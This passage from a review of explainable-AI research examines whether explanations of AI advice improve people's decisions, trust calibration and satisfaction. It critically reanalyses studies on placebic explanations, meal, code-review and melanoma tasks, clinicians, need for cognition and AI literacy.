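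In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to AI by asking 30 people to plan meals for their mother with a mock nutrition app. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebic ones, such as that the app needed her details because they were "necessary for the algorithm".

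Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw placebic explanations and ten who saw real ones. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, a difference between none and four could be chance (p ≈ 0.09), and Eiband and colleagues only describe their results.

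The placebic text also had some content. People read that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason adds nothing, but the group without explanations may not have seen the claim about the best result. The four people who chose the salad after reading the placebic text said they wanted the best possible result for the mother.

Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with both placebic explanations and no explanation, to see whether a gain comes from the explanations' content.

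Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, made this comparison with 189 people in three equal groups. Participants chose the age at which someone should start claiming US Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over a lifetime. They practised on 10 cases and saw the best answer after each. One group saw only the answer. The second also saw a placebic (uninformative) explanation, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The third saw the answer with a useful explanation, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then decided 10 new cases without help and earned a bonus for accuracy.

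In the test, people missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years if they had seen useful explanations, 2.87 if they had seen none and 3.05 if they had seen placebic ones. The table gives the p-value for each comparison.

| Measure | Useful against placebic | Useful against none | Placebic against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the test | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Bonus earned | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
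| Satisfaction with the practice | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Satisfaction with the AI agent | 0.84 | Not asked | Not asked |
| How much the explanations helped, as rated by users | 0.09 | Not asked | Not asked |

Useful explanations clearly beat placebic ones. Their advantage over no explanation is less certain, because they significantly raised the bonus but did not significantly reduce the error. The two measures come from the same decisions but differ because the bonus treated every miss of four years or more alike. Useful explanations probably helped, by around 0.4 standard deviations.

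Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying. They tested whether the data ruled out a difference of more than half a point on the seven-point scale. The data narrowly ruled this out for satisfaction with the agent (p = 0.048), but not for the other two ratings, which were both somewhat higher for useful explanations.

Test scores were about 0.6 standard deviations higher with useful explanations than with placebic ones. The gap in satisfaction with the agent was only 0.04, so satisfaction was a poor measure of whether the explanations had worked. This may be because two of the three statements used to measure it were about enjoyment. When people rated how much the explanations had helped them, the gap was 0.30. This is smaller than the gap in test scores, but the difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that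 helpfulness ratings fail to capture real differences in quality.

People who made smaller errors in the test were also more satisfied with the practice (r = −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and thought the explanations had helped more (r = −0.32). They gave these ratings after seeing their errors and bonuses, so some may have credited the practice because they had just done well.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used the same three conditions to teach chess tactics. When someone made a wrong move in practice, the agent recommended a better one with no explanation, a placebic explanation (that the move was "the most advantageous") or a useful one (for instance, that it attacked the king and rook at once). On later puzzles without help, people who had seen useful explanations scored higher than those who had seen placebic ones (p = 0.02), but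 neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no explanations.

Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three chess groups, whether people rated the practice (p = 0.50) or the agent (p = 0.85). The researchers had expected any explanation to satisfy people more than none. They suspect the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever a message appeared. With about 30 people per group, the study could also have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

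The chess scores also need some caution because they describe only people's better attempts. The researchers dropped 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had left them unfinished, taken over five minutes or made more than 10 mistakes. They removed a similar share from each group, which makes a serious bias less likely.

Neither of these experiments found that placebic explanations satisfied people more than no explanation. In another experiment, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest. They report in *My, my, how can I resist you?* that fewer of those who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations followed the AI. The evidence that satisfaction ratings can fail to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones is stronger than the evidence that empty explanations reliably please or persuade people.

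### Preferring the format that catches fewer errors

People can also give higher ratings to the less helpful of two real explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photos whether each of 24 meals exceeded a given fat content. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the meals. Eighteen people worked unaided, 19 saw only the AI's advice, and 65 saw the advice with explanations.

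In the meal experiment included in Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis, explanations raised trust from 3.17 to 3.56 on a five-point scale and accuracy from 68% to 74% (g = 0.50), compared with advice alone. The reported p-value for accuracy, 0.02, was calculated as if every answer were a separate observation, although each person gave 24. With only 19 people in the advice-only group, the interval for g runs from about 0 to 1, so the accuracy gain is less certain than the p-value suggests.

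Each person in the explanation group saw two formats. For half of the meals, the AI listed the main ingredients it had recognised. For the other half, it showed four photos of meals it considered similar.

| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| People who preferred this format | 63% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

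People trusted and preferred the ingredient list, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the photos (p = 0.01). A designer who chose the format by its ratings would have picked the one that helped people catch fewer errors. However, these figures imply only a small difference in overall accuracy, about 73% with the list and 74% with the photos. People would be more accurate with the list if the AI were right more than about 83% of the time.

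Buçinca and colleagues also tested a common proxy task, in which people predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. When 183 other people did this with the same meals, 62% preferred the photos, which they also trusted more. That reversal is too large to be chance. People predicted the AI's answers equally well with both formats (64%), so their accuracy did not predict that the formats would differ when people had to catch the AI's errors.

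The researchers suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skim it when making their own decision. In the proxy task, people found the ingredient lists more demanding than the photos. Those making real decisions may have avoided that effort and taken a detailed list as a sign that the AI was competent. In a follow-up, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photos, as in the proxy task. This fits the idea that preferences depend on how closely people read, but the group, mostly graduate students, was too small to establish it.

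In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) found another gap between what people reported and what they did. They asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to Python programs, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o. Every participant saw three changes with only the recommendation, three with reasons added, and three with both reasons and detailed notes attached to particular pieces of code.

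| Shown with the recommendation | Average trust (1 to 5) | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.41 | 67% |
| Reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Reasons and notes on the code | 3.99 | 77% |

Average trust rose with the amount of explanation, but after correction for multiple tests, only the difference between the fullest explanations and no explanation was significant. People followed the most advice when they saw reasons without notes, and only the difference between that condition and no explanation was significant.

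Gao and colleagues suggest that the notes gave people more to object to, and that the extra disagreement may reflect better-informed trust. Their data can't support the second suggestion, because every recommendation matched what the project had decided, so rejecting the AI's advice was always wrong by the experiment's standard. The drop from 89% to 77% might also be chance (p = 0.06 after correction). A fault in the random assignment paired some code changes with some formats too often, which could also have affected the comparison. To learn whether detailed notes make programmers more discerning, researchers would have to include bad recommendations, as Gao and colleagues propose.

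### When higher trust is an improvement

Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the AI's ability. Suppose an AI's recommendations are right for 90% of salaried loan applicants and 50% of self-employed ones, and a bank gets equal numbers of each. A loan officer knows only that the AI is right 70% of the time overall, so she gives every recommendation a 70% chance of being right. The table shows how two explanations might change her estimates.

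| Applicants | AI's accuracy | Her trust without explanations | With a persuasive explanation | With an informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 90% | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Self-employed | 50% | 70% | 85% | 55% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 85% | 70% |

A questionnaire about her overall trust would show a 15-point gain from the persuasive explanation and no change from the informative one. But she can tell from the informative explanation which applications to examine more closely herself. After the persuasive one, she overestimates the AI by 35 points where it is weakest, which encourages overreliance.

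Raising overall trust is still a real gain for someone who underestimates the AI, because it brings her closer to the truth.

Explanations can also lead people to trust a model too much or too little. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

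In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling users what an AI can't do helps them calibrate their trust. In the study, 418 people in the UK rated an AI's assessments of skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, they saw the AI's score for melanoma, a score for how reliable that assessment was, and a map of the parts of the image that had most influenced the assessment.

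Beforehand, one group received little information about the AI. Three other groups saw examples of its confident predictions, its unconfident ones, or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's answer.

This warning did not lower people's trust. On a scale from 0 to 100, the warned group rated its trust in individual predictions about six points higher than the group with little information did (73 against 67). But the warned group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw the same examples without the warning, so the extra trust may have come from the examples. On a general trust questionnaire, the gap between the warned group and the group with little information was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for background differences such as general willingness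 to trust AI.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance, calculated in six ways. For trust in individual predictions, the warned group differed significantly from the group with little information on three of the six. The set of cases a person happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration, while the introductory information added about 3%.

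The researchers think this means people noticed how good the predictions were. But much of the result could be arithmetic. Suppose the AI is right on 11 of the 15 cases one person sees and eight of the 15 another sees, and both rate it at 70. Their ratings are off by about 3 and 17 points, even though neither person noticed how accurate the AI was. The set of cases people saw accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

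Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which lesions were melanomas. All the groups saw the same kinds of explanation during the task, so the experiment tests the effect of introductions to an AI, not of explanations of its answers.

In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) tracked people's ratings while an AI made a mistake and then corrected it. Students played patients with stomach complaints over six simulated weeks. The AI, MediBot, gave a likely but wrong diagnosis, then identified coeliac disease after the treatment failed. In the second of two experiments, 113 students saw either no explanation, written reasons, reasons with charts, or reasons with similar past cases.

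Explanations made little difference in the first two weeks or after MediBot had found the right diagnosis. In the middle weeks, when the treatment was failing, people who saw charts or past cases were more satisfied than those who saw written reasons alone or no explanation. They also trusted MediBot more than people who saw no explanation. Written reasons alone did not significantly improve satisfaction or trust. Ratings collected only at the end would have shown no effect of any explanation.

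Alam and Mueller count this as a benefit, because patients who lose confidence halfway may abandon a system that is working as well as it can with limited evidence. In their story, staying with MediBot was the right choice, but the explanations sustained trust while the diagnosis was wrong. If an AI never corrected itself, the same trust could lead patients to delay getting a second opinion. The experiments included no such AI, so they can't show whether explanations sustain trust only when it is deserved. The participants were also students following a script, and clinicians' trust may respond differently.

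### People affected by a decision

A rejected loan applicant doesn't make the lending decision, but she may want to know whether the bank had her income right, what she could change before applying again, or whether the AI used a fact it should have ignored. Atf and Lewis distinguish a technical account of how a model works from the broader aim of enabling people affected by a result to understand it and challenge it if necessary. An explanation that achieves this aim is valuable to the applicant even if the loan officer would have made the same decision without it.

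Alam and Mueller make a similar case for patients, arguing that medical systems should treat them as active partners in their care. In their first experiment, with 80 students, one group began with a general account of how MediBot works, including a warning that its first diagnosis could be wrong. This group was no more satisfied during the six weeks than people who got no explanation, but at the end they were more likely to say they understood why MediBot had changed its diagnosis. An explanation can therefore improve people's sense of understanding without making them more satisfied.

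Satisfaction has some value even when it doesn't improve decisions. People who work with a system all day have good reason to want it to feel clear and pleasant, and they may stop using an accurate AI that frustrates them. If two explanations lead to equally good decisions, a developer can reasonably pick the one users like better.

The objection is that an organisation can raise satisfaction without giving people anything they can use. Atf and Lewis cite a distinction between "trust enforcement", which means presenting selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which means giving them all the relevant information and letting them decide. Eiband and colleagues worry that companies could use placebic explanations to deceive users, though they think such text might serve as a placeholder until a new system has enough data for a real explanation.

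Researchers who care about people affected by decisions therefore need to test whether those people understand the explanations, as well as ask them. For example, they could give applicants a rejection based on a wrong income figure and count how many find the mistake with each kind of explanation.

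## Which users benefit

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) notes that ornithologists and hobbyists use the same AI in bird-identification apps such as Merlin. If such an app explained that it had recognised a bird by its wing bars, an ornithologist could judge whether that was a good reason, while a hobbyist might have to take it on trust. Explanations could therefore help some users and not others, even when the average effect is small. Researchers have reported several such differences between users, but most of the evidence is weak.

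### What knowledge of the subject could do

For an explanation to expose a mistake, the user must be about to miss the mistake and must also be able to recognise the bad reason. Experts are better at recognising bad reasons, but they miss fewer mistakes in the first place. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of 100 cases:

| User | Mistakes she would miss without explanations | Share of those she catches with explanations | Extra mistakes caught |
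|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 16 | 10% | 1.6 |
| Some experience | 10 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Expert | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |

In this invented example, the novice gains little because she can't judge the reasons, and the expert gains little because she hardly needs them. A researcher who compared only the first two users would conclude that knowledge increases the benefit of explanations, and one who compared only the last two would conclude the opposite. The example leaves out the risk that a user will reject correct advice because the reason looks odd.

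Chen and colleagues list domain knowledge as one source of the intuition people use to decide whether to override an AI, and that intuition can work without an explanation.

### A familiar task and an unfamiliar one

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared a task that people thought they knew something about with one they did not. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

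Each participant judged 32 cases, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's prediction. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw one of two kinds of feature attribution, similar past cases, or counterfactuals. Wang and Yin evaluated each type of explanation by whether it improved people's understanding of the model, helped them notice when the model was uncertain, and brought their trust closer to the level the model warranted.

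*Are Explanations Helpful?* found that many of the explanations met none of these criteria on the forest task. On the reoffending task, feature attribution, which shows how much each fact contributed to the prediction, met more of them. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust calibration even on the reoffending task. The journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, covers three experiments and reaches a similar conclusion, including for a more complex model.

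Wang and Yin chose the two tasks to make this comparison. But counting how many criteria an explanation meets in each task doesn't test whether its effect differs between them. The reoffending task also had more participants, with about 156 per group compared with 112 in the forest task, assuming the five groups in each task were equal. An effect of the same size was therefore more likely to reach significance in the reoffending task.

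The tasks also used different data and models, either of which could have changed the results. People may overrate their knowledge. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, unaided people predicted reoffending less accurately than the AI did. None of the three criteria measures decision accuracy, so an explanation could meet all three without improving anyone's decisions.

### Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma

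A better test gives the same task to people with different amounts of experience. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, with 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists. Each clinician judged whether the skin lesions in 15 magnified images were melanomas or harmless moles. They did this in three phases, at least two weeks apart, without being told that the images were the same each time.

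Clinicians worked alone in the first phase and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw which features the AI had detected, such as black dots near the edge of the lesion, with the relevant part of the image outlined and the strength of the evidence stated. The AI's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 81% in testing.

Clinicians' balanced accuracy without AI was 66.2%. The table shows the results for the other two phases. Its averages for confidence and trust combine Chanda and colleagues' figures for cases where the AI was certain and cases where it was uncertain.

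| Measure | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in their own diagnosis (1 to 10) | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis (1 to 10) | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The AI's advice raised accuracy by about six points (p < 0.0001), and the explanations added another 0.9 points (p = 0.34). Fifty-two clinicians did better with explanations than with advice alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. The p-value implies an interval from a loss of about one point to a gain of about three. The 0.9-point gain is equivalent to an effect size of roughly 0.08, close to Haag's average of 0.09.

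Explanations also made clinicians agree with the AI more often (p = 0.009). Assuming the AI was right on 81% of the lesions they saw, they agreed with it about 1.8 percentage points more often when it was right and 4.9 points more often when it was wrong, although the second increase could be due to chance. By these estimates, these explanations would improve accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 73% of the time.

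In the study by Chanda and colleagues, average trust and confidence each rose by only about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale, or 3.5%, with explanations. They report increases of 17.5% in trust and 12.3% in confidence, probably because they averaged the percentage change for each image. If a clinician's trust rises from 2 to 4 on one image and falls from 4 to 2 on another, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%, although her average trust has stayed the same.

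The tests also treat 1,714 ratings as independent, although each clinician gave about 15 of them, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence. Everyone saw the explanations last, after judging the images twice, once with the AI. Some of the increase in trust and confidence could come from familiarity with the images and the AI.

Trust depended much more on whether clinicians agreed with the AI. They rated their trust in its diagnosis at an average of 7.6 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. When both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians tended to trust the AI more if its reasons overlapped with the ones they had given in the first phase (correlation 0.23). So experts seem to compare an AI's reasons with their own, but this may only make them surer of what they already believed.

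Chanda and colleagues conclude that explanations most helped clinicians with the most experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification. The correlation between clinicians' experience and their change in accuracy from the second phase to the third was 0.20, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.37. Experience was therefore associated with only about 4% of the variation in that change.

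The researchers say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but the reported p-value of 0.03 matches an uncorrected test. They registered a plan before collecting data, but don't say whether it included this correlation. The difference between groups may also be partly due to chance. Clinicians who rarely performed dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with advice alone and the largest drop when explanations were added. With only 15 images per person, a group that happens to score unusually well in one phase will tend to score lower in the next.

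### What a count of clinical studies can show

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images. They counted the direction of the results in studies that measured each outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
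| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

About two-thirds of the studies in the second row found better decisions, but some compared explanations with advice alone and others compared them with no AI at all. We therefore can't tell from this total how often explanations themselves improved clinicians' decisions, and it doesn't necessarily contradict Haag's small average.

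Ud Din and colleagues count 23 positive results for explanations. In one of these studies, Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from scans. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's advice and 88.5% when the AI also showed a heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues count the full six-point rise as a positive result for explanations, but the advice accounts for 5.2 points of it and the remaining 0.8 could be chance.

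Two other experiments in the review also had an advice-only condition. Coloured heatmaps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists, and 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer were less accurate with detailed explanations than with the simplest form of advice. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when 16 readers were shown similar past cases, and specialists gained most. It is unclear from the review whether the readers already had the AI's advice when their accuracy was 78.8%.

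Counting positive studies can also mislead when studies are small, and the median study in the review had only 10 evaluators. Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. The largest study, with 118 participants, isn't evidence about clinicians, because its participants were not medical experts. They trusted counterfactuals more than two kinds of feature attribution, and preferred them. Ud Din and colleagues still use the study as their strongest evidence that example-based explanations, in which they include counterfactuals, are promising for clinicians.

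Conditions in a hospital may also differ from those in an experiment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 45 physicians in a working emergency department received an AI's predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so the heatmaps could not improve those diagnoses.

### When explanations make clinicians more doubtful

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found only ten studies that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, two reported that trust could rise or fall, two found no effect and one reached no conclusion.

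Some positive results come from asking clinicians their opinion. In a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found an AI's results easier to explain were more inclined to trust it. Like the correlations that Atf and Lewis pooled, this association doesn't show that adding an explanation would change anyone's trust. In another study, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed.

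Naiseh and colleagues ran both studies in which users could trust the AI too much or too little, working with physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. In the first, which used interviews and design sessions with 24 people, participants generally liked the idea of explanations but doubted their accuracy. Some skipped explanations that seemed long, complicated or irrelevant. Others misunderstood the explanations or looked to them only to support decisions they had already made.

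In the second study, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong ones. Several also said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some explanations took too much effort to understand. The same system could therefore discourage some people from using it and lead those who do use it to rely on it too much.

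Ud Din and colleagues describe a clearer case of lower trust, in which ten radiologists trusted an AI less after seeing heatmaps that located prostate lesions poorly. The radiologists were right to become more doubtful if poor heatmaps came with poor diagnoses, but if the diagnoses were good, the heatmaps discouraged them from using good advice.

### Specialists and other doctors

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study by Gaube and colleagues in which 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine examined chest X-rays, with or without marks on the image to explain the advice they received. The marks improved accuracy among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042), but not significantly among the radiologists (p = 0.12). Neither group became more confident in its diagnoses.

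The researchers recruited both groups, so the comparison was part of the design, but the two p-values don't test whether the benefits differed. If the marks also raised radiologists' accuracy and the two estimates were equally precise, a gap this large would occur by chance nearly three-quarters of the time even if the true effects were identical. The study's title also limits the finding to correct advice. When the advice is correct, a doctor who follows more of it will look more accurate, even if she can't recognise incorrect advice.

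The X-ray result suggests that explanations help people with less specialist knowledge, while the melanoma result suggests they help people with more. Both could be true if the benefit is largest for people in the middle, as in the example at the start of this section. But both results are so uncertain that chance is a simpler explanation.

Other comparisons are too small to establish which users benefit. In an experiment described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, seven therapists and ten laypeople assessed the movements of stroke survivors using counterfactuals and feature attributions. With so few people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in how the two groups responded to the formats only if that difference was at least about one and a half standard deviations.

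Vaccaro and colleagues had far more data, and their meta-analysis found that synergy did not vary significantly with the type of participant. That result covers combinations of people and AI in general, so it doesn't rule out a difference in how experts respond to explanations. Synergy did vary greatly depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. A user's skill relative to the AI may therefore matter more than their profession. For example, a radiologist with 20 years' experience may still be worse than an AI at reading one kind of scan.

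### Willingness to think

An explanation can't help a user who doesn't read it. Psychologists call a person's enjoyment of effortful thought "need for cognition" and measure it with a questionnaire.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. For example, a design might hide the AI's answer until the user has made her own decision. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw only the advice and an explanation. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most.

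The comparison group also received explanations, so this result doesn't show whether explained advice is better than advice alone. Lower overreliance doesn't guarantee higher accuracy either, because people may also reject correct advice more often.

People with a higher need for cognition benefited more from the forcing designs on average. Buçinca and colleagues set out to check for this difference because they wanted to know whether their designs would widen inequalities between users. The finding is therefore more credible than a pattern found by searching through many traits, but it still needs support from a direct test of the difference in benefit.

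*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments that did include advice without explanations. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. Partial explanations, which the researchers hoped would make people think more, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it further. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more.

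Those results fit Fok and Weld's theory, because people can check a path or a grammar correction for themselves. Fok and Weld also predicted that an incomplete path could still help.

The cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues offers one reason why people who enjoy thinking might benefit more from explanations. Suppose checking an AI's answer brings an average benefit worth two cents. One person finds the effort as unpleasant as losing three cents, and another as unpleasant as losing five, so neither checks. An explanation that halves the effort lowers these figures to 1.5 and 2.5 cents, so only the first person starts checking. If it cut the effort by three-quarters, both would check. Someone who already found the effort worthwhile would have checked without an explanation.

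On this account, a very clear explanation could help reluctant thinkers more than keen ones, because reluctant thinkers would otherwise accept the advice without checking it. Researchers could test this by varying how easy an explanation is to check and measuring whether the gap between the two groups narrows.

Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* mentions a larger experiment on people's scepticism about ChatGPT's answers, which found a similar effect of need for cognition. Riva, quoted in the article, thinks professionals in fields such as medicine and law may be more willing to accept designs that slow them down. He says users of consumer products usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. If he is right, forcing designs will be easiest to introduce where people have good reasons to think carefully.

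### Knowledge of AI

AI literacy, a general understanding of how AI models work and where they fail, could affect how people read an explanation. Someone who doesn't know that the bars in a loan chart describe the model may take the longest bar as proof that the fact it represents predicts repayment. More knowledge could also make people who can read the chart too confident that they understand the model.

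There is little evidence to choose between these possibilities, and the papers Haag pooled had too little data on users' knowledge of AI to test them. That knowledge is fairly easy to measure. For example, Wang and Yin asked participants about their technical and algorithm literacy, and their familiarity with the task, before they made their first decision.

However, even if people with higher AI literacy benefit more from explanations, literacy may not be the reason. People who know more about AI may also be better educated or have a higher need for cognition, and either could account for the larger benefit. Studies would also need large samples, probably thousands of people if the average effect is as small as the one Haag found.

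Researchers can't randomly assign AI literacy, so they could randomly assign training instead. They could teach half of the participants how to read an explanation and give the other half an unrelated lesson of the same length. Half of each group would then see advice with explanations, and the rest would see advice alone. If explanations helped the trained group more, the training would be the likely cause. Naiseh and colleagues' proposals for better prescribing tools included training for clinicians and screens where users confirm a decision before it takes effect.
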